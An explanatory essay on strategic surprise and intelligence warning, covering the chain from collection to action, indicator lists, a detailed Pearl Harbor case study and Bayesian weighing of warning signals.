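# Strategic surprise and telling warning signals from noise

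## What strategic surprise is and how warning works

A strategic surprise is an event that overturns a government's working assumptions, catches it unprepared and forces it into a major response. The usual examples are Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in October 1973, al-Qaeda's on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001, and Hamas's on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Governments keep intelligence services partly to prevent such surprises. The part of intelligence work devoted to this is called warning, which means noticing a growing danger and telling the people who can act while there is still time. In most of the well-known cases the services already had evidence of what was coming, and much of the literature on warning is about why that evidence did not help.

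Writers define strategic surprise differently. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, uses Ariel Levite's definition, in which a government suddenly realises that it has been acting on a mistaken perception of threat, having failed to predict a grave danger to its vital interests or failed to prepare for one. Such a surprise need not involve fighting. Barnea's list includes the Berlin Wall in 1961, the oil embargo of 1973 and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's peace initiative of 1977, which was a welcome surprise. Barnea was replying to Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise* (2024), which deals more narrowly with surprise at the very start of a war. The narrow sense gets most of the attention because the military advantage can be enormous. On the opening day of the Six-Day War in 1967, about 200 Israeli aircraft destroyed more than 400 Egyptian ones.

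Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, add that the surprised person must be a decision-maker responsible for the matter, and that the event must warrant a major response. They accept the odd consequence that leaders partly decide whether a surprise is strategic, because they choose how strongly to respond. Everyone knew that a satellite was possible, but Sputnik shocked Washington in 1957 because the Soviet Union, a supposedly backward country, had launched one first. The United States set up the research agency now called DARPA the next year, and the size of that reaction is part of why Sputnik counts as a strategic surprise.

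### Failures that resemble it

Tactical surprise concerns the time, place or manner of an attack that the victim expects in some form. The Normandy landings of June 1944 are an example. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst who specialised in warning from 1949 until she retired, points out in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that the German High Command could see the Allied build-up in Britain and knew that an invasion across the Channel was coming. Allied deception still misled it about where and when. The landings did not change Germany's general understanding of the war.

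A government may also accept that a danger exists and still not prepare for it. Langan Riekhof and Lin count COVID-19 as a surprise because leaders busy with current events had treated a pandemic as a remote possibility despite numerous warnings. It is arguably better classed as a failure to prepare, since leaders already accepted that pandemics happen.

Leaders can also make a bad decision on good intelligence. Mobilising an army may deter an attacker, but it may also provoke a strike that would otherwise not have come, and it is expensive and alarms the public. Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* treats these as real reasons for leaders to hold back. A leader who believes the warning may hold back for these reasons and then be attacked. That leader took a risk and lost, and better intelligence would not have changed the decision.

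We can tell these apart by asking what the responsible people believed the day before. As Langan Riekhof and Lin observe, an event can surprise even leaders who were warned about it, because the warning came too early, sounded improbable, or did not suit their plans.

### Wrong about the move, or wrong about the game

*Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (Bar, 2025) uses the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise. In a situational surprise, a known opponent makes a move that the victim had thought unlikely at that time or in those circumstances. In a fundamental surprise, the victim had never considered the event possible, because its whole understanding of the contest was wrong.

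Bar classes October 1973 as situational, since the Egyptian and Syrian armies were exactly what Israeli intelligence spent its days watching. The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 was fundamental for the Western services, which knew little about the religious opposition and relied on the Shah's own secret police for an account of the country's stability. Bar counts 11 September as fundamental too, because American intelligence requirements did not include the use of a hijacked airliner as a weapon. (Israel had thought of it, and had run exercises in stopping such a plane, if need be by shooting it down. One government's unthinkable event was another's drill.)

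The distinction matters most after the surprise. A service that misjudged a familiar enemy already has the linguists, files and agents it needs to recover, while a service facing an unfamiliar one has to build them during the emergency, and extra money speeds that up only a little. The two kinds of surprise can be hard to tell apart, though. Bar calls 7 October 2023 a situational surprise that looked like a fundamental one, because Israel knew Hamas in extraordinary detail, as its later operations showed, but still had no adequate warning. A service can know every enemy unit and be wrong about what the enemy wants, and it is debatable whether that mistake is situational or fundamental.

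Woods, Dekker and colleagues, who write about accidents, say that fundamental surprises are hard to learn from because people have to admit that something "impossible" happened and expand their vocabulary to describe it. In one of their cases, people had noticed an earlier fire overseas but thought it irrelevant until a fire broke out locally.

Intelligence officers also distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows and is hiding, such as the date a general staff has set for an attack. A spy or an intercepted message could in principle reveal it. A mystery is a question that nobody can answer yet because the answer depends on things that have not happened, such as whether a crowd will come back tomorrow and whether the soldiers will fire on it. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, makes a similar distinction in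 different terms, separating sudden hostile action by a unified actor from "system shock", the abrupt failure of a state or an economy that no single actor planned. In such a shock, even the people inside the system cannot forecast the tipping point, so stealing their papers would not tell an analyst when it will come.

Most real warning problems mix the two. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute, so even a perfectly placed spy could have reported each planned date accurately and still been wrong about when the attack would come.

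### The chain of warning

Analysts describe evidence as signals or noise, terms from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to a particular coming event. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant, ambiguous or misleading about that event and competes with the signals for attention. Reports don't arrive labeled as one or the other, and the same report can be a signal of one event and noise about another.

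Between the signal and any useful response lie six steps: collection, interpretation, the decision to warn, delivery, belief and action.

Collection fails when an intelligence service gathers information mainly about dangers it already has in mind. Bar compares this to a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. The service then takes what it finds as confirmation that it looked in the right place.

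Interpretation fails when analysts who hold related evidence never combine it. In 1962, Grabo recalls, one group of American analysts worked on the Soviet Union and Berlin and another on Latin America. Soviet leaders seemed to expect a settlement over Berlin that year, but hardly anyone asked whether this might be connected to Cuba until the missiles were there.

Analysts fail to warn in time when they wait for one more report. According to the CIA training aid, they fear crying wolf, being wrong, upsetting the group's consensus and annoying their superiors. Grabo adds that rigorous academic training can make them more hesitant, because it teaches people not to draw conclusions from the thin evidence available.

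Delivery fails when a report is worded or arranged so that the reader misses the analysts' judgement. Editors add qualifications, or the alarming sentence appears on page four of a factual survey. Grabo singles out the statement that an adversary *can* attack if he decides to. A busy official may take it to mean that no decision has been made, when the analyst thinks one has.

Officials disbelieve a warning when they trust their own theory of the adversary more than the person warning them. Grabo thinks senior officials are especially prone to this because they see less of the detailed evidence and so rely more on what they already believe.

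Action breaks when a convinced leader cannot take, or does not take, the step that would meet the danger.

A chain like this is fragile. If each of the six links held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). Real links are not independent, and the dependence can make matters worse. A service that decides early on that no threat exists collects less intelligence, and the shortage of evidence then seems to confirm its judgement.

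This is one reason to separate strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is notice that a danger of some kind is growing. It may come months ahead and leaves time for diplomacy or mobilisation. Tactical warning is notice of the place and time of a specific attack. In its strictest sense, it comes from a radar screen or a front-line commander when the attackers are already moving. Grabo argues that strategic warning makes tactical warning usable. A radar operator who hasn't been told that an attack is likely may explain away what he sees.

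The border between strategic and tactical warning has never been settled. Grabo asks which kind a warning early on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, would have been, but does not answer. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found the literature so inconsistent that he recommends phasing out both terms. He would instead classify warning by function, from scanning for unfamiliar threats to persuading a particular official to act. The older terms remain useful only for describing how a government can know that war is coming without knowing that the attack will come the next morning.

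### Indicator lists

American analysts developed the indicator list for this work. Around 1948, the year the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, the intelligence agencies began listing the steps that Moscow would or might take before starting a war. Each step is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. Grabo insists on this distinction because it separates what analysts expect from what they observe. For example, "the enemy would call up reservists" is an indicator, while a report that the enemy called up reservists on Tuesday is an indication.

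The military entries include mobilisation, units leaving their home bases for forward positions, the requisitioning of civilian transport, movements of ammunition and fuel, and unusual secrecy. Political entries are easy to write but much harder to use. A government must move its troops before it can attack, but it has to take few political steps, and a threatening speech may be a bluff or a bargaining move. The early lists treated the whole communist world as one opponent. In the 1950s analysts wrote special lists for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia, and later separate ones for the Soviet Union and China when the two countries fell out.

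Grabo insists that analysts cannot arrive at a warning by counting indications on a list. She compares warning to a trial, where a few good facts may convince a jury that a large body of evidence would not. The timing of indications can also mislead, because large troop movements are often complete well before the attack, and the last ten days or two weeks may bring fewer new indications than the month before. An analyst who reads only the latest reports will then think the danger is passing. She recommends exhaustive research by specialists who go back through months of old material and don't have to produce a daily bulletin.

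She also holds that a minority of analysts, scattered across the agencies, has been right in crises more often than the majority. She may be right, but her evidence comes largely from remembered crises that ended in an attack. Minorities who predicted wars that never came are less likely to be remembered, and without counting them nobody can say how accurate the dissenters were overall.

### Capability and intention

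A warning must assess both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions. Many states could attack a neighbour on any given day but hardly any do, so an intelligence service that reported only capabilities would describe a permanent emergency. Intentions alone are no better a guide, because a hostile government without the means to attack poses no immediate military threat. Under an old military rule, intelligence should estimate only what an enemy can do. That is sound for a commander in the field, who could lose the army by guessing wrong about intentions, but the rule would be useless if applied to a whole government.

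The rule also assumes that capabilities are easy to measure and intentions impossible to know. Grabo disputes both assumptions. Before China's offensive in Korea in November 1950, the number of Chinese troops sent to Manchuria was probably at least double most estimates. In the 1950s the United States considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force. In Laos, analysts had little doubt that North Vietnam meant to push supplies south, but had great trouble working out how much was getting through.

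Her most useful claim is that a huge and sudden build-up is often the best single piece of evidence about intention, because states rarely undertake one without at least expecting to use it. She calls this a probability, since a government may mass troops to extract a concession and send them home when it gets one. The United States prepared to strike the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in October 1962 but never did, because Moscow agreed to remove them. Grabo argues that an observer who had predicted an attack would still have been right about Washington's willingness to strike, which was the reason Moscow gave way.

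### When nobody accepts the warning

Grabo's axiom is that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. Her example is again Korea in 1950. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that their troops would enter the war if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel. On 15 October President Truman and General MacArthur met on Wake Island, each with an assessment that China was unlikely to intervene. By about 26 October Chinese soldiers were fighting in Korea, and the Americans had taken prisoners and identified units. On 15 November the interagency committee that judged enemy intentions reached a conclusion that Grabo considers a substantial warning, though it could have been more forceful. American and United Nations forces continued to advance towards the Chinese border. On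 26 November the main Chinese offensive struck them, and they had prepared no defences against it.

The United States had warning, judging by what was on file, but it had failed by Grabo's standard because no order changed. She thinks one staff officer who convinced MacArthur could have mattered more than anything the agencies in Washington wrote. She has a stake in the question, having served the government's main warning committee throughout its existence from 1950 to 1975, but it is a matter of record that no orders changed.

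The axiom makes the analyst answerable for the listener's judgement, and so rewards the most insistent analysts. After the 1973 war, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, complained that the warnings he had received were ambiguous, poorly sourced and not repeated often enough, but an official can nearly always say that. An analyst can guard against the complaint by presenting the worst case every time, which Grabo rejects because it would soon destroy the service's credibility. A verdict of plain failure also seems too blunt when the collection was good, the analysis was right and one man did not listen. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) instead places outcomes on a spectrum from full success to complete failure.

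### How the field grew

Modern study of the subject begins with Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), whose central problem is sorting signals from noise. Barton Whaley's book on the German invasion of the Soviet Union followed in 1973. Israel's Agranat Commission reported in 1974, after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Robert Jervis wrote on misperception in 1976, and Richard Betts (1982) doubted that surprise could ever be eliminated. Further studies followed from Zvi Lanir (1983), Michael Handel (1984), Ariel Levite (1987) and Ephraim Kam, who wrote *Surprise Attack* (1988). Grabo wrote her textbook in the early 1970s, but an unclassified version appeared only in 2002. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004. The Israeli army and security service held inquiries after the attack of 7 October 2023, and Gat (2024) and Barnea, Bar and Ikani (2025) renewed the debate.

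## Pearl Harbor: were the signals there?

Wohlstetter could write her book because the American government had published nearly everything it knew. It investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor eight times between December 1941 and May 1946. The last inquiry, by a joint committee of Congress, printed the evidence from all eight in 39 volumes, including secret Japanese telegrams that American codebreakers had read. Historians can follow, often message by message, what officials in Washington knew and what they told the two commanders in Hawaii. Admiral Husband Kimmel led the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the soldiers assigned to protect it in harbour.

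On Sunday 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet moored at Pearl Harbor. American losses were 2,403 dead, eight battleships, ten other vessels and more than 100 aircraft, according to *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Pentagon review of how the government had treated the two men. Japan lost 29 aircraft and a few submarines.

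### What Washington was reading

By the autumn of 1940 the US Army had built a copy of the machine that Japan's foreign ministry used for its most important telegrams. The Americans called the machine Purple and the intelligence from diplomatic decrypts Magic. A naval officer, Alwin Kramer, carried the translations to a handful of readers. According to Johnson's *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*, they had a few minutes with each telegram, kept no files, and had to remember the earlier ones. Hardly anyone had the job of comparing them. Kimmel and Short were not among the readers, although Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, and his chief war planner, Admiral Richmond Turner, both testified that they thought Kimmel was getting Magic.

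The November telegrams, quoted in the Navy's 1945 Hewitt Inquiry (in ibiblio's *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*), revealed a deadline. Tokyo first told its ambassador in Washington to reach an agreement by 25 November, then extended the deadline to the 29th, after which "things are automatically going to happen". Officials in Washington correctly concluded that war was probably days away, but the telegrams did not include the place of attack. It was natural to expect an advance into Southeast Asia, where Japan could seize the oil that the United States had stopped selling it. An attack on the Soviet Union also seemed possible. Turner had expected one in August, and in October Stark told the fleet that it was a strong possibility.

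The decrypt that has caused the most argument concerned Hawaii itself. On 24 September Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. The Americans intercepted the request but did not decrypt it until October, because the consular code had a low priority. People later called it the "bomb plot" message. At the time, Johnson writes, its readers took it for preparation for sabotage. It could also have been routine. Japanese consuls reported on ships at Manila, Seattle and San Francisco as well, and the head of naval intelligence testified that the Japanese were known for collecting every scrap of information. Joseph Rochefort, who ran the Navy's codebreaking unit in Hawaii, told the first inquiry that its files held hundreds of such messages, and Station HYPO's *Foot Notes* (2018) quotes him calling them "just trash". (He was speaking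 less than a month after the attack and had a professional interest in that answer.)

It is unclear whether anyone in Washington saw more in the request, because two accounts are hard to reconcile. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest of the congressional report, records that no high-ranking officer there gave the request the significance it later acquired. Johnson says that Laurance Safford, the head of naval codebreaking, drafted a blunt warning to Kimmel about a possible attack and that Turner's side blocked it. Kimmel never received the request or the follow-ups that Washington translated in the first days of December, in which Tokyo asked for reports twice a week and then even when no ship had moved. Yet Japanese officers questioned after the war did not list the consul's berthing plan among the information the attackers had used.

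### The missing carriers

The Americans could not read Japan's main naval code, so they relied on traffic analysis to follow the Japanese fleet. This means working out where ships are from their call signs, the direction of their transmissions and who is talking to whom. The Japanese navy changed its call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December, although it had previously waited six months between changes. By 2 December nobody had picked up signals from four of the carriers for more than two weeks, and Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, told him that he had no reliable information on them.

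A second change of call signs within a month suggested that a big operation was coming, but the southern advance would have explained the change. The carriers' radio silence could also be innocent, since a carrier in a home port has little need of long-range radio, and Japanese carriers had disappeared from radio traffic before. A naval intelligence bulletin dated 1 December placed most of them in home waters. Kimmel accepted this and did not tell Short that any were missing.

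### Ten days of warnings

Stark sent Kimmel a telegram on 27 November, which he called a "war warning" in its opening line. He expected an aggressive Japanese move within days, and suggested the target would be the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. He told Kimmel to carry out a "defensive deployment" in preparation for the war plan. Kimmel took this to mean that he should continue the patrols he had already started around Wake and Midway. He kept his ships in port, with their bows towards the entrance so they could leave quickly.

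General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, warned Short that hostile action was possible at any moment and told him to carry out reconnaissance without alarming the civilian population. Short decided that the danger was sabotage by local residents and reported his precautions against it. His reply did not mention reconnaissance, and apparently nobody at the War Department noticed the omission.

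Officials in Washington and the commanders in Hawaii made reasonable but wrong assumptions about what the others were doing. Officials in Washington assumed that the forces in Hawaii were on guard, while the commanders there assumed that they would be told if Hawaii became a target. Short thought that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel thought that the Army had its radar, guns and fighters at readiness.

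In the first days of December, Tokyo ordered many of its diplomats to destroy their codes. Washington told Kimmel about this four times between 3 and 6 December. Almost every expert witness later agreed that it meant war, but Kimmel testified that he had not thought it vitally important. According to *West Wind Clear* (Hanyok and Mowry, 2008), Tokyo expected that in a crisis its diplomats would have to destroy secret papers and might lose contact with home. A government may destroy its codes because it is about to attack or because it fears an attack. The US Navy was itself ordering the destruction of American codes on outlying islands. Japanese diplomats were burning papers in London, Hong Kong, Singapore and Manila as well as Washington, so the news was as consistent with a war to the south as with any other possibility.

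Kimmel did not tell Short about the code-burning either. Short said later that the news would have affected him more than anything else and led him to order a more serious alert. But according to some testimony, Short's own intelligence staff had learned of it by about 3 December and told him. His claim is weak evidence in any case, because he made it after he had been disgraced.

### The last morning

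On the evening of 6 December, Kramer delivered the first thirteen parts of a fourteen-part Japanese reply to the American negotiating terms. The last part arrived overnight, as did a separate order telling the ambassador to deliver the full reply at 1 p.m. on Sunday. The Navy had decrypted that order before 7 a.m. but had no translator on duty and had to wait for the Army to translate it. One o'clock in Washington was 7:30 a.m. in Honolulu. It was also the middle of the night in Malaya, where Japanese troops were landing at about that time, so a reader who noticed the hour could have sent the warning to the wrong place.

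Marshall warned all the Pacific commands to be on the alert, though he wrote that he did not know what the hour meant. Army radio could not reach Hawaii that morning, so the message went by commercial cable, and Short's staff decoded it about four hours after the attack.

Two tactical warnings came from Hawaii. A little over an hour before the first bombs, the destroyer *Ward* attacked a submarine close to the harbour entrance. There had been false submarine contacts before, and duty officers tried to confirm this one. Then an Army radar crew picked up a large formation of aircraft more than 130 miles out. The officer they telephoned was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. After the attack, the radar crew also plotted the Japanese planes flying back north, which would have shown a search party where to look for the carriers. Kimmel said he did not receive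 that information for two days.

### Too much evidence, and the wrong expectation

Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, argued that the United States had a great many facts, but that the useful ones lay among a larger number pointing to Siberia or Southeast Asia. Different agencies held them, secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed them, and nobody combined them. Officials also noticed what they already expected to see. An analyst who thinks the Japanese navy is going south will assume that carriers whose radios are silent are in port as a reserve, while one who fears a raid on Hawaii will find the same silence alarming. Traffic analysis alone cannot settle which of them is right. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor*, a study from the CIA's files, adds national stereotypes and wishful thinking to the expectations that misled officials. American experts had underrated what the Japanese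 navy could do.

Most of the evidence that competed with the signs of an attack on Pearl Harbor was true, so calling it "noise" can mislead. Japan was about to strike south, and it attacked the Philippines and Malaya within hours of Pearl Harbor. Analysts understood that operation fairly well, but they mistook it for the whole Japanese plan. The raid on Hawaii was meant to keep the American fleet from interfering with the southern operation.

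Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and SKMurphy (2018) reprints much of that foreword. He thought the government had been thoroughly alert but had expected the wrong thing. He was less worried about analysts misreading signals than about their "poverty of expectations", which he described as "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". Planners find a contingency strange if they have not considered it, and then judge it improbable because it is strange. Schelling also pointed out that a good deterrent can make a superb target. The United States had moved its fleet to Hawaii in 1940 partly to restrain Japan, but the move put the fleet within Japan's reach.

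Schelling's diagnosis fits Washington better than Hawaii, where officers had considered just such an attack. In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, passed on a report from the Peruvian envoy that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble came. In February Kimmel wrote to Stark that he thought a surprise attack there possible. In March the two air commanders on the island, General Martin and Admiral Bellinger, described an air attack on the fleet that came without warning from intelligence, and the Army Pearl Harbor Board noted, in ibiblio's *Critical Period*, that they had ranked air attack as the main threat to Hawaii. By December, though, little in the daily routine reflected this. The Army stored its anti-aircraft ammunition some distance from the guns and kept its fighters on four hours' notice. An alert in 1940 had ended without an attack.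 As the Japanese force approached from the north, it took bearings on the radios of American patrol planes and could tell that they were searching only to the southwest.

### Why the signals look louder now

Readers of the warnings listed above already know that the attack followed, which affects how they interpret them. Wohlstetter noticed that the noise had faded from most histories of Pearl Harbor, making the real signals look unnaturally clear.

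In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome raises people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them how probable each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. A third group, told that the Gurkhas had won, put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those not told the result. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their estimates.

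People who wrote about Pearl Harbor often had a stake in who won the war, and some concluded that warnings so obvious could only have been ignored on purpose. Johnson follows one such story, which John Toland published in 1982. A young sailor in San Francisco had plotted some unexplained radio bearings in the North Pacific. When he heard about the raid, he decided that they must have come from the Japanese carriers and that President Roosevelt must have known. Naval codebreaking experts interviewed him decades later, and he could not tell them where the bearings came from or how anybody had identified them as Japanese. The attack had made an unidentified transmission look like a signal. To test the record fairly, we have to judge what each item was worth on the day it arrived, which Blum and Paté-Cornell later tried to do with probabilities.

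### The case that there was nothing to hear

In *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor*, the historian of codebreaking David Kahn (1991) rejects Wohlstetter's assumption that the evidence was there. He argues that American intelligence had collected nothing about an attack on Pearl Harbor, so better analysis would have had nothing to work on. Ariel Levite had earlier also attributed the failure to collection, after comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway six months later, when the Navy was reading enough Japanese naval traffic to lay an ambush.

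Much of the record supports the view that the intelligence Washington could read did not reveal the attack. Magic was diplomatic traffic, and Tokyo did not tell its diplomats about the plan. When it extended the November deadline for an agreement from the 25th to the 29th, it told its ambassadors that the reasons for the original date were "beyond your ability to guess". The attack force kept radio silence. The strongest evidence is the unread naval code. A later study by Frederick Parker of the National Security Agency found that messages in this code would have revealed where the carriers were. Layton, who knew the work, speculated that Rochefort's unit might have broken the code in time if Washington had not moved it to a different one, used by Japanese admirals, which never yielded anything.

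The claim that nothing pointed to Hawaii is false if taken literally. Grew's report named Pearl Harbor, and the September request concerned the exact positions of ships there. Neither was strong evidence alone. Grew's report was diplomatic gossip that nobody could check, and it arrived ten months before the attack. The request could have meant that Japan was planning sabotage or was just being thorough. The congressional committee thought that Kimmel should have received the request, but conceded that nobody could have concluded from it that Japan meant to bomb the harbour. Kahn and Levite explain better than Wohlstetter why nobody predicted the target.

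But a garrison can move ammunition to its guns without knowing that it is the target. Kimmel and Short knew that war was imminent and that Japan favoured surprise attacks, and Kimmel also knew about the carriers. Dorn concludes that this was enough to justify more vigilance than they chose. On higher alert, they might not have found the Japanese fleet, but they could have reduced the damage. The Army's anti-aircraft batteries did not come into action during the first wave, and only four of its fighters took off. A shortage of intelligence collection also cannot explain what happened to the radar report, which was accurate and early enough to be useful.

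Richard Betts made a related objection in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989), that Levite's standard for a warning was too strict. If only specific and reliable evidence counts, most of the famous failures are by definition failures to collect evidence, and nobody has to explain why leaders so often fail to act on ambiguous evidence. Betts also doubted the comparison with Midway. By June 1942 the two navies were at war, and no American admiral needed persuading that Japan might attack. In December 1941 a commander still had to weigh the risk of alarming the public or provoking a war that diplomacy might yet avoid. Levite published a reply, but Betts is persuasive on this point. The Midway comparison shows that good intelligence helps a fleet already at war, but not how much it would have influenced commanders in peacetime.

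### What to fix

If Kahn and Levite are right, the remedy is more codebreakers, linguists and agents. Some of this would have cost little in 1941. Washington gave diplomatic messages priority over military ones because it had too few people to decode both, and one Japanese-language translator on duty on the Sunday morning of the attack might have saved several hours.

Wohlstetter expected less from intelligence collection. "No magic, in code or otherwise, will provide certainty," she wrote, and plans would have to work without it. She wanted analysts to make their assumptions explicit. She also wanted governments to prepare a range of responses, so that a commander with ambiguous evidence would have options between doing nothing and mobilising fully. Betts's argument supports a similar conclusion, since it emphasises what leaders will do with imperfect warning.

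The congressional committee that investigated the attack wanted the Army and Navy to merge their intelligence services, officers to make a career of intelligence work, and Washington to send its own interpretation along with important intelligence. It also proposed that officials who were unsure whether to pass information to an outpost should pass it on. Stark had hesitated to send out the one o'clock message because he thought his commanders were already alert and did not want to confuse them. Under the committee's rule he would have sent it, but officials would also have sent the reports from Manila and Seattle and the forecasts about Siberia. If Wohlstetter was right about the noise, those extra reports would have made the real warnings harder to notice.

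Acting on a warning that gives no location also takes resources, and Kimmel did not have enough aircraft to search every direction around Hawaii for weeks. As Dorn points out, he could have supplemented them with cruisers and destroyers on picket duty. But he would still have had to decide which direction to watch most closely, and most of what he knew pointed southwest.

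## How much a signal should count and when to raise the alarm

An admiral who hears that the Japanese carriers have gone silent has to decide how much the news should change his estimate of the chance of an attack, and then whether that chance is high enough to justify putting the fleet to sea. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century result in probability, addresses the first question. Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory, which addresses the second, in the 1950s, partly from work on radar.

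### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if an attack is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no attack is coming. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), described CIA trials in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a machine multiplied the odds of war by that ratio. If they thought a troop deployment was twice as likely before a war as at other times, the ratio was 2 and the odds of war doubled. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

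An item's likelihood ratio does not depend on how alarming the item sounds. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example from a later CIA project on the risk of an Arab-Israeli war. An analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days at 10 percent. Then the Israeli finance minister declares on the radio that the economic situation is one of war and scarcity, not peace and prosperity. The analyst thinks the minister would be 99 percent likely to say this if Israel were planning an attack, and 80 percent likely if it were not. The ratio is about 1.24, so the probability rises only from 10 percent to 12, because the minister would probably have said this anyway.

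In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) warned analysts that most of the evidence for their favourite explanation often fits the other explanations just as well. He compared such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

The absence of an event can also be evidence, if one of the possibilities should have produced it. Since analysts mostly receive reports of things that happened, Schweitzer's group sometimes added an item to the list and asked how likely it was that *only* the reported events would occur if an attack were coming.

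### An army that exercises every autumn

Suppose an army exercises near a neighbour's border in nine autumns out of ten and hardly ever goes there at other times. The neighbour's analysts put the chance of an attack in any given month at 1 percent. Then they learn that three divisions have moved to the border. An army about to attack would do this, say, 99 percent of the time.

An army planning to attack would make such a move 99 percent of the time. In April, an army with no plan to attack would make it only 3 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 99/3, or 33, and the probability of an attack rises from 1 percent to 25 percent. In October, an army with no plan to attack would make the same move 90 percent of the time. The ratio is then 99/90, or 1.1, and the probability rises only to 1.1 percent, even if the satellite photographs are identical to those from April.

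An analyst in October has to look for whatever would set this year's exercise apart. If an army preparing to attack hands out live ammunition 60 percent of the time, and an army on exercise does so 5 percent of the time, the ratio is 12. Live ammunition is therefore much stronger evidence than the three divisions, and seeing it handed out raises the probability of an attack to about 12 percent.

An attacker can work this out too, and may choose October because of it. Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973. Copple (2024) points out in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that Egypt's call-up of reservists that autumn would have been a significant warning at any other time of year. Analysts who suspect such a plan should start from a higher estimate of the chance of attack every October, but they still can't tell from the troop movement which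 October to worry about.

A signal can also lose its value during a single crisis. Zlotnick describes a big power that threatens a small neighbour and finally invades it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially gives a 5 percent probability to an invasion, 15 percent to heavy pressure without an invasion, and 80 percent to neither. Troop movements towards the border are 90, 80 and 2 percent likely in the three cases. If these movements are the first signal the analyst receives, the probability of an invasion rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent.

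But suppose that weeks of grim warnings and shrill propaganda come first. These are 90 percent likely before an invasion, 90 percent likely if the big power means only to apply pressure, and 2 percent likely otherwise. They raise the probability of an invasion to 23 percent and make a quiet outcome very unlikely. When the troops then move, the probability rises only to 27 percent, because a country that was bluffing would move its troops too. Zlotnick thought experienced analysts would recognise this. They often learn little from evidence that arrives near the climax of a crisis, even though critics later find it glaring.

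### Ten reports from one source

Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios of different reports only if the reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether an attack is coming, receiving one report doesn't change the probability of receiving another. Reports from the same source usually don't meet this condition.

Suppose an agent reports that an attack is coming. His handlers think there is an 80 percent chance that he is honest and perfectly informed, and a 20 percent chance that he is a fabricator who would report an attack regardless. If an attack is coming, he is certain to report it. If none is coming, he will report one only if he is a fabricator, so the chance of a report is 20 percent. His report is therefore five times as likely if an attack is coming as if none is, which raises the probability of an attack from 1 percent to just under 5 percent.

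Suppose the agent now sends nine more reports. A fabricator would have sent those too, so the ratio for all ten is still 5. An analyst who treated the reports as independent would multiply ten fives, get nearly ten million and regard the attack as certain. A report from a second agent, equally reliable and unconnected with the first, would help much more than the nine extra reports, because it would raise the combined ratio to 25 and the probability of an attack to about 20 percent.

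Noticing that reports depend on the same source is harder than adjusting the calculation for it. One agent's story may reach an analyst through a friendly intelligence service, an embassy and a newspaper, none of which names the agent. Schweitzer's group asked analysts to rate only one of two items when they saw that the two overlapped. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat dependent sources as a single source and revise its credibility each time it reports, which means reweighing all its earlier reports. When analysts can't identify a source, they may have to assume that it is a new one, and Blum and Paté-Cornell concede that this assumption is dubious.

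Zlotnick noticed that an analyst can count the same opinion twice, once in the starting odds and again in the low rating of a report that contradicts it. In 1962, an analyst who thought Moscow would never do anything as foolish as shipping missiles to Cuba would also tend to doubt the refugees who said they had seen some.

Analysts also need to reweigh old evidence, because governments change their minds. A sincere Soviet assurance in July about weapons in Cuba is weak evidence of Soviet policy in September. Schweitzer's group handled this crudely, by dropping older items and recalculating from a fixed span of recent ones.

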